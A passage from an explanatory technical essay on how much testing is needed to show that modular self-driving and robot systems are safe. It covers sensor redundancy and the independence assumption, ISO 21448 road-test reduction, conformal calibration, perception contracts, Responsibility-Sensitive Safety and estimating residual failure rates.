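The square root allows for ordinary sampling noise. When the error never occurs, only the last term remains. At 95% confidence it is about 12/m, four times the bound given by the zero-failure rule. Corollary 1 applies the lemma to all T errors on the same m examples. It replaces δ with δ/T so that, by the union bound, all T estimates hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. It then multiplies each estimate by its c and multiplies the results together.

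Suppose a tester has a million examples and each of three errors occurs in 100 of them. With c = 1.1 and 95% confidence, each factor is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ and their product is about 4 × 10⁻¹². This is about 250,000 times smaller than 1/m, even though the tester may never have seen all three errors together. To reach the paper's figure of 10⁻¹⁸, the tester would need about 16 million examples with none of the three errors.

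The mathematics is sound, but the car example does not have three factors of 10⁻⁶. On a busy road there is nearly always a vehicle directly ahead, so multiplying by the probability of a dangerous position barely reduces the product. Most of the reduction has to come from using several detectors that rarely miss the same vehicle.

### Redundant sensors in the 2017 paper

This is central to the 2017 paper's argument about sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three separately engineered subsystems, based on different technologies such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). Each classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority. The combined system therefore misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it at once. Similarly, at least two subsystems must be wrong at once to produce a dangerous "ghost", a nonexistent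 hazard that makes the car brake hard in front of traffic.

The paper assumes that every pair of subsystems is approximately independent. If each subsystem misses with probability at most p, a pair misses together with probability at most cp². There are three pairs and two kinds of error, so the combined system makes a dangerous sensing error with probability at most 6cp². For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour and c = 1, p can be as high as 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. By the zero-failure rule, confirming that bound on p takes about 230,000 hours of recorded driving, in line with the paper's "order of" 10⁵ hours. Testing the combined system directly would take billions of hours.

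The saving in test time remains large even if c is much higher than expected. The necessary test time grows with the square root of c, so c = 1,000 raises it to about 7 million hours, still about 400 times less than testing the combined system directly. A developer therefore does not have to justify a figure as precise as 1.1.

The paper gives only qualitative support for any particular value of c, with no measured error rates. Radar works in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while cameras handle those objects better but work poorly in bad weather. Cameras and lidar both work less well in fog, heavy rain and snow, but the paper argues that the camera then tends to miss objects while the lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there, and that these count as different errors.

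According to the 2017 paper, hardware failures, software bugs and sensing mistakes could still cause an accident for which the car is to blame, even with a driving policy that the paper presents as provably safe. Its example of a hardware failure is again an exploding tyre. The goal of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to all three causes, but the formula 6cp² covers only sensing. For hardware failures and bugs, the paper refers to the targets and development processes in ISO 26262. This is better than assuming that they hardly ever happen, but it gives no test count for accidents in which all the sensing subsystems were right.

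### The test count for R

A tester can measure R only by running the whole system. By the zero-failure rule, showing that R is at most 10⁻⁸ with 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10⁸ trips on which all modules work and the car does not fail. At an average of ten miles per trip, that is 3 billion miles. A fleet that covered 200 million miles in such trips without a failure could show only that R is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

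If a car completes 3 × 10⁸ trips without failing, the tester has already shown that P(h) is at most 10⁻⁸ and doesn't need the module terms. With far fewer trips, the module terms may be tiny, but the measured bound on R is not. After a million failure-free trips, the modules in the example above contribute 4 × 10⁻¹² each, whereas the best measured bound on R is 3 × 10⁻⁶. Their sum is 3 × 10⁻⁶, the same bound an end-to-end car would get from those million trips. The reduction in testing that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua claim for the entire system therefore comes from the value they assume for R.

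Testing R separately has one advantage, which is that collisions caused by module failures do not count against it. Suppose a fleet has 30 collisions in 3 × 10⁸ trips and investigators trace every one to a module failure. The car as a whole fails about once in ten million trips, but R is still below 10⁻⁸. If engineers then improve the modules until the sum of their failure probabilities is 10⁻⁹, the ceiling on P(h) falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ without another 300 million trips. This works only if R stays the same when the modules change, and the example of the fog-proof detector and the wet road showed that it may not.

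Approximate independence can also reduce the count for R, but only for causes that someone has named. For example, the probability of a collision from a burst tyre is the probability of a burst multiplied by the probability that a burst leads to a collision. Tyre records can supply the first number, and deliberate bursts on a test track can supply the second. The method needs a list of the errors that must coincide to produce the failure, and no such list exists for a cause that nobody has thought of. After estimating every named cause, testers still have to bound the remainder by test driving, prove it absent or assume it is small.

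### Whether anyone can check independence

Engineers identified a separate problem with the module terms decades before the 2016 paper. In the 1980s and 1990s, developers of critical software hoped to improve reliability by having separate teams write versions of the same program and combining the outputs by vote. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA's Langley Research Center, showed how much the resulting reliability figure depended on assuming that the versions fail independently.

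In one example, three versions of a program each fail on one execution in a million and run once a second for an hour. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together during the hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without the independence assumption, the probability could be anything from zero to about 10⁻², which is up to a million times higher.

Testing cannot easily establish that versions fail independently. If the voting system is to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours, every pair of versions must fail together less than once in 10⁹ hours, and observing such a rare coincidence takes as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each version fails once in 10⁵ hours, so independence predicts that a given pair will fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. Suppose coincidences really happen once in 10⁷ hours, which makes c 1,000 in the terms of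 the 2016 paper. A laboratory could run the system for a hundred years and would most likely see none. It might then declare the versions independent and publish a failure rate over 300 times too low.

Where failures are frequent enough to observe, the assumption that programs fail independently has fit the data poorly. In a 1986 experiment, as Butler and Finelli report it, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs. Two independent programs with that failure rate would fail together about once in two million inputs. Knight and Leveson found far more coincident failures than independence predicts and rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level. Other groups confirmed the result, although there was some dispute about the experiments' credibility.

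Versions fail together partly because careless programmers make the same mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that even versions developed entirely separately will tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. For example, suppose a car has two detectors, 1% of trips are foggy, and each detector fails on 1% of foggy trips and never in clear weather. Each fails on one trip in 10,000, so multiplying their rates gives 10⁻⁸. Even if their failures in fog are independent, they fail together on one trip in a million, which is 100 times the product, so c is 100. With a third detector of the same kind, the product of the three rates would be 10,000 times too low.

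If the same situations are hard for both detectors, and to the same degree, c is 1 + v², where v is the standard deviation of the failure probability across situations, divided by its mean. In that case, c is 1.1 when v is about 0.32, whereas v is nearly 10 in the fog example. A c of 1.1 therefore means either that each detector is about equally reliable in all situations or that the two tend to fail in different ones.

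The second possibility is the best argument for combining cameras and radar. If cameras fail in fog and radar fails near metal barriers, c can be below 1. Knight and Leveson's programs all came from one specification and had no such physical differences, so their result does not directly apply to sensors. Butler and Finelli themselves accept that independence is reasonable for hardware faults in electrically isolated components. But software processes the data from both sensors, and networks trained on similar examples may share blind spots even if the sensors do not.

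### What prior knowledge can supply

If testing cannot establish independence, the case for it has to rest on other knowledge. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua openly describe their method as using prior knowledge, which raises the question of how much such knowledge can reasonably contribute.

Littlewood and Strigini use Bayesian statistics, in which a tester starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. A tester who starts with no particular belief and sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000. A tester who concludes from the same 1,000 hours that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours must have more or less believed that before the test began. Nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior belief, which needs its own evidence.

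A good record of past projects gives only limited confidence in the next one. Suppose a company has used the same development method ten times and every product met its target. If nothing was known about the method beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of 11/12 that the next product will too. An 8% chance of missing the target is far too high when the target is one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini also find that combining such a record with a long failure-free test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

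Structural analysis calculates a system's reliability from its parts and how they fit together. It works well for mechanical and electronic equipment. For software, Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers usually take the structural model from the design itself, so the model leaves out mistakes such as omissions in the specification. The calculation therefore misses these omissions, which typically add to R.

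Prior knowledge is more convincing when it concerns a particular mechanism. A developer can study why radar fails and whether fog contributes, and the answer need not be very precise because the 2017 formula tolerates a large c. There is also some general evidence that diversity helps. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that using several versions can clearly be expected to improve on a single one, but they report no agreement about how much. This is a good reason to fit both cameras and radar to a car, but it does not justify a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

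A tester can sometimes avoid assuming independence. The equation P(g) = P(z₂) × P(z₁ | z₂) is exact, and the assumption entered only when the paper replaced P(z₁ | z₂) with P(z₁). A tester who can place vehicles in dangerous positions on purpose, or pick such moments out of existing recordings, can measure the miss rate in those positions directly. If a certain dangerous position arises once in 1,000 hours and the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the tester has to show a miss rate of at most one in a million in that position, which takes about 3 million examples of it. Collecting them by ordinary driving would take 3 billion hours, which saves nothing over testing the whole system directly, so the method depends on the quality of the staged or recorded examples.

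### Shorter road tests under ISO 21448

Car makers face these choices under ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, for example because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) examines ways to shorten the road tests that a safety case under this standard needs. The supplier Continental, which employs two of the six authors, funded the research.

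Their starting point is the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. The system may brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision, so the standard derives an acceptable rate from how often human drivers cause such collisions. If A is the acceptable rate per mile and α is the permitted chance of passing a system that is not good enough, the car must drive

distance = −ln(α) / A

without the hazardous behaviour. This is the zero-failure rule again, with a factor of 3.0 for 95% confidence. The standard's example uses only 67%, which brings the factor down to 1.1. Betschinske and colleagues state that 99% confidence would make the test 4.6 times longer than 67%. By the formula it is about 4.2 times, since 4.6 is the factor for 99% itself. If an unjustified braking occurs before the end, the test is failed, and simply driving further to dilute the failure would invalidate the statistics.

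The paper rates ten ways to reduce the distance and describes the ratings as subjective. Three of them are close to the ideas in the 2016 paper:

- A tester can break down the harm. If only one false braking in ten leads to a collision, the acceptable rate of false braking is ten times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the test is ten times shorter. The probabilities in this calculation may depend on the system, and the usual version gives no confidence level for them.
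- A tester can break down the hazardous behaviour into a trigger and the system's response to it, like the dangerous position and the missed vehicle above. Each part gets its own estimate, and the error allowances add up. Estimating the response from new road data costs extra driving. Recordings from an earlier car would avoid that, but nobody has an established way to show that they are valid for the new one.
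- A tester can use redundancy and set separate, lower targets for each channel. This requires detailed knowledge of the system's interior and an analysis of failures that the channels share. Betschinske and colleagues add that it mostly suits smaller functions, because a second, fully independent channel for something as complex as emergency braking is rarely affordable or desirable.

Extreme value analysis, one of the other methods, might in principle apply to R. It fits a statistical distribution to near misses and extrapolates from them to collisions. In studies that Betschinske and colleagues review, it gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics after much less driving than the zero-failure rule requires. A developer could apply it to the near misses on trips where all modules worked. However, the results depend heavily on how one measures closeness to a collision, and some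 failures, such as a burst tyre, have no near misses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar objection to counting how often a safety driver takes over, because the relation between near accidents and accidents probably does not hold in the rare, difficult cases.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that every method is incomplete or has another substantial weakness, and that none can fully replace road testing. The standard also requires evidence about unknown hazardous scenarios, for which it recommends exploration on real roads and long-term fleet tests. Decomposition and redundancy can shorten the test for an identified hazard, such as false braking, but they offer little help with unidentified hazards, which are a large part of why R is hard to bound.

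### Training data and validation data

A developer needs data both to train a system and to validate it. The abstract of the 2016 paper claims that modular systems need exponentially fewer training examples, but the paper's own proof is about validation. For training, it only cites a standard result that the number of examples needed to learn to within failure probability ε is proportional to 1/ε and to the richness of the set of systems the learner chooses from. A later paper that Shashua co-wrote, *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022), likewise describes the 2016 result as a gap in "verification sample complexity" and notes that that result gives no case in which intermediate labels make learning feasible.

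Wies and colleagues give such a case. The learner receives a string of bits and must predict whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. Gradient-based training is known to do badly on this task when the training data contain only the final answers. Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network learns the task in a reasonable number of steps if the data also contain the answers for pairs of hidden positions, then for groups of four, and so on. They extend the result to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and show under standard assumptions that no efficient algorithm can learn some of these problems from final answers alone.

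Their proof contains a bound closely related to the direct bound. The probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error probabilities of the steps. This bound needs no residual because the final answer is the last step, so it is right whenever every step is right. The direct bound does need one, because a driving system can fail on the road even when none of its modules does.

More recent theoretical work studies how the amount of training data needed depends on the number of steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) considers a rule that, like a language model, produces one symbol at a time and reaches its answer after T steps. A learner that sees only final answers may need a number of examples that grows in proportion to T. If the examples show all the steps, the number grows at most with the logarithm of T.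 *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) improves this second result by showing that the number need not grow with T at all. It also shows that almost any growth rate between constant and linear can occur when the learner sees only final answers.

These results support the intuition that labelled intermediate steps make learning easier. But the factor 1/ε remains in all of them, so reducing the error a hundredfold still takes at least about a hundred times as many examples in the worst case. They also define the correct answer as the output of the correct steps, which makes R zero by assumption.

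*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye, May 2026) makes a different argument, about training. It starts from the observation that in driving data, several actions are often equally correct and difficult situations are rare. A network trained by stochastic gradient descent changes slightly after each example. Because drivers in the same ordinary situation choose different actions, ordinary examples keep pushing the network in random directions, and this noise can outweigh what it learns from the rare ones. If a situation has probability p, its signal grows like p × T over T training steps, while the noise grows like √T. The network therefore needs a number of steps proportional to 1/p², so a situation half as common takes four times as much training.

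The effect on the overall error depends on how much of the data is rare. In the model, halving the error takes 16 times as much training with a moderate tail of rare cases and about 1,000 times as much with a heavier one. The model is a small artificial network in which 90% of examples are of one common type and have random labels, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how strong it would be in a car. The essay says that end-to-end learning may still work. Its argument should favour modules more for tasks such as detection, where a vehicle is either there or not, than for planning, where a modular car also has several good options.

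If the argument is right, an end-to-end car will need a lot of training to reach a low failure rate. The argument does not cover how often a modular car fails when its modules work, and showing by testing that this probability is at most 10⁻⁸ would still take 300 million trips without a failure.

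## Formal verification that removes the residual within a model

A proof can take the place of some of this testing. An engineer first writes down what a learned module must deliver, for example a map on which every real obstacle lies inside an area marked as occupied. The engineer then proves that the rest of the system stays safe whenever the module delivers this. The proof covers every situation that the mathematical model allows, so R is exactly zero within the model, and the direct bound shrinks to

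P(h) ≤ P(g)

where g is the event that the learned module misses its specification. The engineer then needs data only for this one probability. But the proof also needs a model of everything outside the module, such as how the vehicle moves and how other road users behave, and it covers a real trip only if the trip fits the model.

### A calibrated detector and a cautious planner

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, apply this strategy to a four-legged robot that has to cross a room without hitting any chairs. An off-the-shelf neural network takes depth-camera data and draws a three-dimensional box around each chair it finds. Some boxes are too small or in the wrong place, so the method enlarges every box by a fixed margin, which it chooses in three steps:

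1. Collect rooms from the distribution that the robot will meet. Dixit and colleagues simulated 400 rooms, each eight metres square, with one to five chairs based on designers' models of real furniture.
2. In each room, run the detector from 2,000 positions and find the smallest margin with which the boxes cover every visible chair from all of them. This margin is the room's score.
3. Sort the scores and use one near the top of the range as the margin for all future rooms.

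Statisticians call this method conformal prediction. If a new room comes from the same distribution as the calibration rooms, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all the scores. With 99 calibration rooms, the new score has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the 90th-lowest calibration score. This figure is an average over all possible sets of calibration rooms. Dixit and colleagues used a slightly stricter cut-off so that the guarantee would hold with 99% confidence for the set they collected. They accepted a 15% chance of missing part of a chair, which gave a margin of about 0.75 metres.

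The margin affects the map, and therefore the route and the views the detector has to handle, so it has to be large enough at every position. A margin that suffices on average may be too small at the positions the robot visits. If it suffices at all 2,000 positions, it works for any route through them, and the planner builds its routes from those same positions.

With 0.75 metres added on every side, a few chairs would block most of the room, so the robot treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far has marked it occupied. If the boxes in each view cover all the visible chairs, the overlap of the boxes covers them too. Areas the camera has not yet seen count as unknown.

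The planner keeps the robot inside the known free space. It also avoids any state from which a collision would be inevitable, such as moving too fast towards the edge of that space. The robot therefore cannot hit a chair if the margin is large enough for the room. This means the probability of a collision in a new room is at most 15%. In the bound, a module failure is a room where the margin is too small from at least one position, and the residual R is zero.

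The robot hit nothing in 100 new simulated rooms. Dixit and colleagues also calibrated a smaller margin, 0.05 metres, on errors averaged over positions. With this margin, the robot mistook part of a chair for free space in 54% of rooms and collided in 14%. Changing one weight in the planner moved these figures to 64% and 2%, so the collision rate with one planner setting poorly predicted the rate with the other. The larger margin led to no collisions with either setting.

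They then tested a real robot in 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. With the margin from the simulation, it was safe in 90% of the trials. With the averaged margin, it misjudged free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Three unsafe trials in 30 are consistent with a ceiling of 15%, but also, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 24%. The theorem did not strictly cover these trials, because the rooms were real and most had more chairs than the calibration rooms, so the results are better read as encouraging evidence that the margin carries over from simulation.

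A failure probability of 15% is far too high for a car, and lowering it takes much more data. With 400 rooms and 99% confidence, the method cannot give a ceiling below about 1.1%, even if it uses the largest score as the margin. A ceiling of 10⁻⁸ would take about 460 million rooms, the same number as the zero-failure rule requires at that confidence. The proof removes R but does not reduce the data needed to bound the module term, unless the developer can split that term into nearly independent errors. However, the data can come from recordings or simulated rooms, and a new planner does not require a new calibration if it uses the same positions.

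### Hazards that are not obstacles

In the chair experiments, safety means not hitting anything, so a robot that walks between two traffic cones into a closed-off area would count as safe. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, apply a similar strategy to hazards of this kind. A vision-language model generates rules from the camera image, such as keeping away from the area around a wet-floor sign. A second network locates the sign, and a controller changes the robot's commands as little as possible to keep it out of that area.

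The paper proves that the robot stays out of hazardous areas for a whole trip with at least a chosen probability. The proof assumes known equations of motion and a lower limit on how reliably perception detects a hazard at each distance. The paper certifies a probability of 90% using detection rates from its own tests.

Ravichandran and colleagues also sorted the failures in their trials by cause. In 60 simulated runs, two failures came from a wrong or late rule and one from a wrong location. The controller never failed to enforce a rule that the robot had located correctly, which is the kind of failure that belongs in R. Even if perception worked in all the other 57 runs, and the runs were a random sample of the robot's work, the absence of such failures would only put R below about 5%. On a real robot, four of 30 runs failed, again because of the rules or locations.

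A conventional safety filter that only avoids obstacles, tested for comparison, failed in all 30 simulated tasks designed to lead the robot into a forbidden area or onto an unsuitable surface. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so the result doesn't estimate how often the filter would fail in ordinary use. It does show that a filter can do what its proof covers while the robot does the wrong thing, because the proof used too narrow a definition of safety.

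### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a specification for a module that estimates the state of the vehicle, such as its position in the lane or its distance from the car ahead. For each true state, the contract lists the estimates that the module is allowed to give. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** the module's estimate is always on the list, in every environment that the contract covers.
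- **Correctness:** the controller keeps the vehicle in a safe region if it acts on any estimate on the list.

Conformance means the module works, and correctness makes the residual R zero. Engineers can often prove correctness from the equations of motion, but they usually have to test conformance on data because nobody has equations that predict a neural network's output in fog.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract to correct a car's perception while it drives. The contract gives the allowed estimates for each true state, but the car has no access to its true state, so they use the contract in reverse. Given an estimate, the car computes which true states could have produced it and acts as if it were in the riskiest one. For example, if any true distance from 22 to 35 metres can produce a reported distance of 30 metres, the car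 brakes as if the distance were 22 metres.

The theorem has three premises. The controller must be safe when perception is perfect, the module must conform to the contract, and any command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one. Because the module conforms, the true state is among the candidates, so the state the car picks is at least as risky as the true one. A command that is safe in the picked state is therefore also safe in the true state. The car stays in the safe region at the next step, and the argument repeats.

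They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but in only nine with its learned detectors, and those nine were all in clear weather. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. Those 33 runs took an average of 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

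The logs showed that conformance had broken down in all 12 remaining failures. Miao and colleagues had trained a neural network on about 5,000 examples to produce the reversed contract, and on separate test data the true state was among the candidates only 91.2% of the time. They point out that any contract learned from data can have such gaps. They also chose five of the six kinds of weather because they were extreme, so these figures do not measure how often the method would fail in ordinary driving.

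The premise about risk is also open to question. The weights in the risk measure were chosen by trial and error. The premise is plausible for the distance to the car ahead, since braking that is hard enough at 22 metres is also hard enough at 30, but it is less plausible for steering. Suppose the riskiest candidate places the car near the right edge of the lane, where it needs to steer sharply left. If the car is actually near the left edge, and slightly closer to the centre than the candidate position, the same command could take it out of the lane. The theorem does not cover such a case, even if the module conforms perfectly.

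### The no-collision theorem of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Other drivers make their own decisions, which are harder to model than chairs. The 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues addresses this with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the legal duty to take reasonable care. The simplest formula gives the distance that a car must keep from the one ahead:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

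Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during its response time ρ and must then brake at a rate of at least b. B is the hardest braking by the front car that the rear car must allow for. If the formula gives a negative number, the required distance is zero. With both cars at 30 metres per second, a response time of half a second, and illustrative values of 2, 5 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B, the distance is about 55 metres.

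When the gap falls below d, the situation is dangerous and the rear car has to make a "proper response", which here means braking as the formula assumes. The paper defines similar responses for lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users.

The proof proceeds step by step through time. Two cars cannot collide until the gap between them has become dangerous. When the gap first becomes dangerous, it is still just long enough for the rear car to stop in time if both cars behave as the formula assumes. The cars therefore either return to a safe gap or stop without touching, and the argument starts again. The rules apply to one pair of road users at a time and are designed so that the responses to different neighbours never conflict. Therefore, no collision can happen if every road user always responds properly.

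That condition excludes a front car that brakes harder than B. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the required distance in the example rises to 66 metres, and a car that kept only 55 may hit it. The rear car would have to keep 111 metres away to allow for a front car that stops dead, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that traffic could not flow normally at such distances. They want regulators to set limits such as B. The theorem also excludes collisions caused by other road users who break the rules, for instance by swerving into a car that has traffic on all sides.

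Hidden road users require further assumptions. A car may assume that a vehicle behind a building is not approaching unreasonably fast, and that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Suppose the car ahead swerves around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, and the car behind hits that vehicle because it can neither stop nor change lanes. The car behind followed every rule, and the car ahead, which broke one, is not part of the collision. The paper concedes that nobody is clearly responsible. If every module in the rear car worked correctly, the collision counts towards R.

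Finally, the theorem does not cover the hardware failures and software bugs that the paper leaves to ISO 26262.

For a single car in real traffic, the rules are meant to ensure only that it does not cause an accident. Whether R is then close to zero depends on the definition of system failure, h. Many of the excluded cases remain in R if h means any collision, as a passenger might prefer, but not if h means only a collision for which the car is to blame.

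### Failures that a proof leaves out by name

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) is unusually explicit about what its proof does not cover. In its design, a large neural network drives the car, while a simpler safety layer looks for obstacles with lidar. Earlier work derived which obstacles the safety layer is certain to detect, based on their height and distance. This gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses such an obstacle, the safety layer brakes.

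An earlier version of the design often braked for obstacles in the next lane. In the new version, the safety layer uses the network's lane detection to tell whether an obstacle is in the way. The network is unverified, so Bansal and colleagues had to prove that using this information does not weaken the guarantee. They represent the software as a graph whose arrows show how faults can spread. The guarantee holds if the information comes from a function that neither feeds the network's obstacle detector nor depends on it. If the function feeds the detector, the guarantee fails, because one fault could disable both the detector and its backup.

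The guarantee covers a single fault, in which the network misses an obstacle and everything else works. The paper explicitly excludes brake failures, sensor failures, faulty lane detection and obstacles that move, except those moving away from the car. It also excludes several faults at once, although it compares the designs in one such case. Suppose the network misses an obstacle and also gets the lanes wrong. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault by itself makes the car act unsafely, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does so if nothing intervenes, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probabilities of unsafe behaviour are then as follows, with illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5:

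| Design | Probability of unsafe behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) | 92% |
| Safety layer without lane information | f₁ | 20% |
| Safety layer with lane information | f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) | 56% |

The paper calls the added risk of using lane information marginal. The theorem does not establish this, since the added risk depends on f₃ and on how often both faults happen together. The two functions are independent only in the sense that neither uses the other's output. In the test car, both belong to one network and use the same camera and lidar data, so bad weather might impair both.

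Bansal and colleagues tested the designs in CARLA, with ten runs per design in each scenario. They imitated a missed obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road. With an obstacle in its lane, the network alone crashed every time, while both versions with a safety layer always stopped. With an obstacle in the next lane, no design crashed, but the network alone finished all ten routes, the older safety layer finished one, and the new one finished seven. Under the conditions of the proof, the new safety layer is clearly more useful than the older one. All the runs had clear weather, working sensors and stationary obstacles, so they provide no evidence about the excluded failures.

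### What the assumptions add to the bound

A theorem of this kind shows that the system cannot fail when all modules work and all the proof's assumptions hold. Every real failure must therefore involve a module failure or a broken assumption. If the proof has n assumptions, a₁ to aₙ, the union bound gives

P(h) ≤ module sum + P(a₁ fails) + … + P(aₙ fails)

As with module failures, this ceiling is loose wherever a broken assumption does no harm.

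The proof always assumes, among other things, that the vehicle and its surroundings behave as the equations describe. A burst tyre, black ice, a load that shifts in a bend or a cause nobody has thought of breaks this assumption. The proof moves these causes out of R and into the assumption, but does not make them any less likely.

The evidence for such models varies. Dixit and colleagues fitted their robot's equations of motion to motion-capture recordings and let the planner allow for a limited error, which is good evidence for one robot on one floor. Their calibration can cover sensor errors by treating them as part of each room, but covering errors that change over time would require extending the method. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) assumes that the equations of motion and the largest possible disturbance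 are known, and tests its method only in simulation. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to say which features of the environment affect perception.

Models of other people are the hardest to support, and the 2017 paper's objection to testing cars in simulators shows why. A simulator might predict the accident rate of one driving policy almost perfectly. But a new policy might, once in 100 million cases, make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes an accident, and the simulator may not include their reaction. The same objection applies to the limits in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. For example, how hard people brake may depend on what the automated car near them has just done.

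Defenders of the strategy can reply that engineers can check listed assumptions one by one, which they cannot do with a bare assumption that R is small. Miao and colleagues tested their controller separately with perfect information, then used the logs to trace the remaining failures to conformance, so they know which part to improve. Some assumptions are easier to test than the whole car. Any vehicle with suitable sensors can record how hard other cars brake, and most of those records remain useful after a software update. Showing that an assumption very rarely fails still takes a huge number of trips, but the developer's own test cars do not have to make them.

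A system can also enforce some assumptions itself. For example, Chou and colleagues' planner keeps the robot in a "trusted domain" close to its training data, where their limit on the perception error holds with high probability.

A car can monitor other assumptions on the road by comparing its actual motion with the motion its equations predict. A burst tyre would show up as a difference even if no engineer had listed burst tyres, so this monitoring offers some protection against unknown causes. It helps only if the warning comes early enough, and at 30 metres per second a car travels 15 metres in half a second. The car can also monitor only what it can observe. It cannot directly check whether its distance estimate conforms to a contract, because it has no access to the true distance, and it cannot detect that a hidden driver is speeding until that driver comes into view. The monitor is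 itself a module that can fail, and the emergency stop it triggers relies on the same tyres and brakes.

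## Simulations and experiments in which the modules are made to work

A proof can show that R is zero within a mathematical model. For an existing system, an experimenter can estimate R by replacing each module's output with the correct one and counting the failures that remain. This is easy with a simulated car, because the simulator stores every vehicle's exact position and can pass it to the planner, the part that chooses the car's path and speed. For other systems, people can correct the modules' outputs by hand.

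The experimenter can also leave the modules unchanged and look only at the trials on which they all worked. This measures R as the bound defines it. Supplying correct outputs measures a slightly different failure probability, R*, which includes the inputs on which a module would have failed. In the earlier fog example, R was 1 in a million with the old detector, but R* would be about 3 in a million, because supplying correct detections in the fog adds the collisions on wet roads.

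R* can replace R in the direct bound:

P(h) ≤ module sum + R*

Supplying correct module outputs changes nothing on inputs where all modules already work, so the system still fails on any of those inputs where it failed before. The failures in the experiment therefore include every failure that happens with all modules working. This assumes that a working module produces exactly what the experimenter supplies. In practice, a module usually counts as working if its error is within some tolerance, while the supplied output has no error.

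### An image-captioning system corrected by hand

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, corrected every module of a system that captions photographs. A detector lists words for what it finds in the image, from a vocabulary of 1,000. A language model, which is not given the image, turns the words into 500 candidate sentences. A reranker then compares the candidates with the image and picks one. Paid online workers judged 57.8% of the system's captions for 1,000 images satisfactory.

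Other workers added and removed words in the detector's list, struck out candidate sentences that were clumsy or made no sense, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten. After each correction, the rest of the system ran again on the corrected input.

| Corrected module | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

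The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but correcting the reranker helped more. With all three modules corrected, 13.1% of the captions were still unsatisfactory, almost a third of the original 42.2%. The test used 1,000 images, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 15%, so sampling error is small.

It is less clear how much of the 13.1% belongs in R*. One photograph showed a guitar, which was not in the detector's vocabulary. In another, the detector correctly listed a horse, but the language model gave the scene such a low probability that none of its sentences described it. The workers could delete bad sentences but not write good ones. If the language model is required to offer at least one accurate sentence, it still failed on the horse picture after the correction. If it is required only to produce fluent, plausible sentences from a list of words, it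 succeeded, and the bad caption counts towards R*.

### A model of road hazards, perception and driving policy

A probabilistic model can treat a car's perception as perfect, even though nobody can correct perception by hand in moving traffic. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* to see how failures of perception and of the driving policy contribute to accidents. The driving policy here includes the planner and any safety monitor that checks the planner's decisions.

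The model represents driving as a series of random moves between eight states. The states are defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is travelling faster or slower than 15 metres per second, and whether it has to brake for a hazard. An accident can happen only in the four braking states, and it counts as serious at the higher speed and minor at the lower one.

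Popov and colleagues used recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate the rates of the 56 possible moves between states. They treated any deceleration of at least 2 metres per second squared as braking for a hazard. Seven of the moves never occurred in the recordings, and another four occurred at most four times each.

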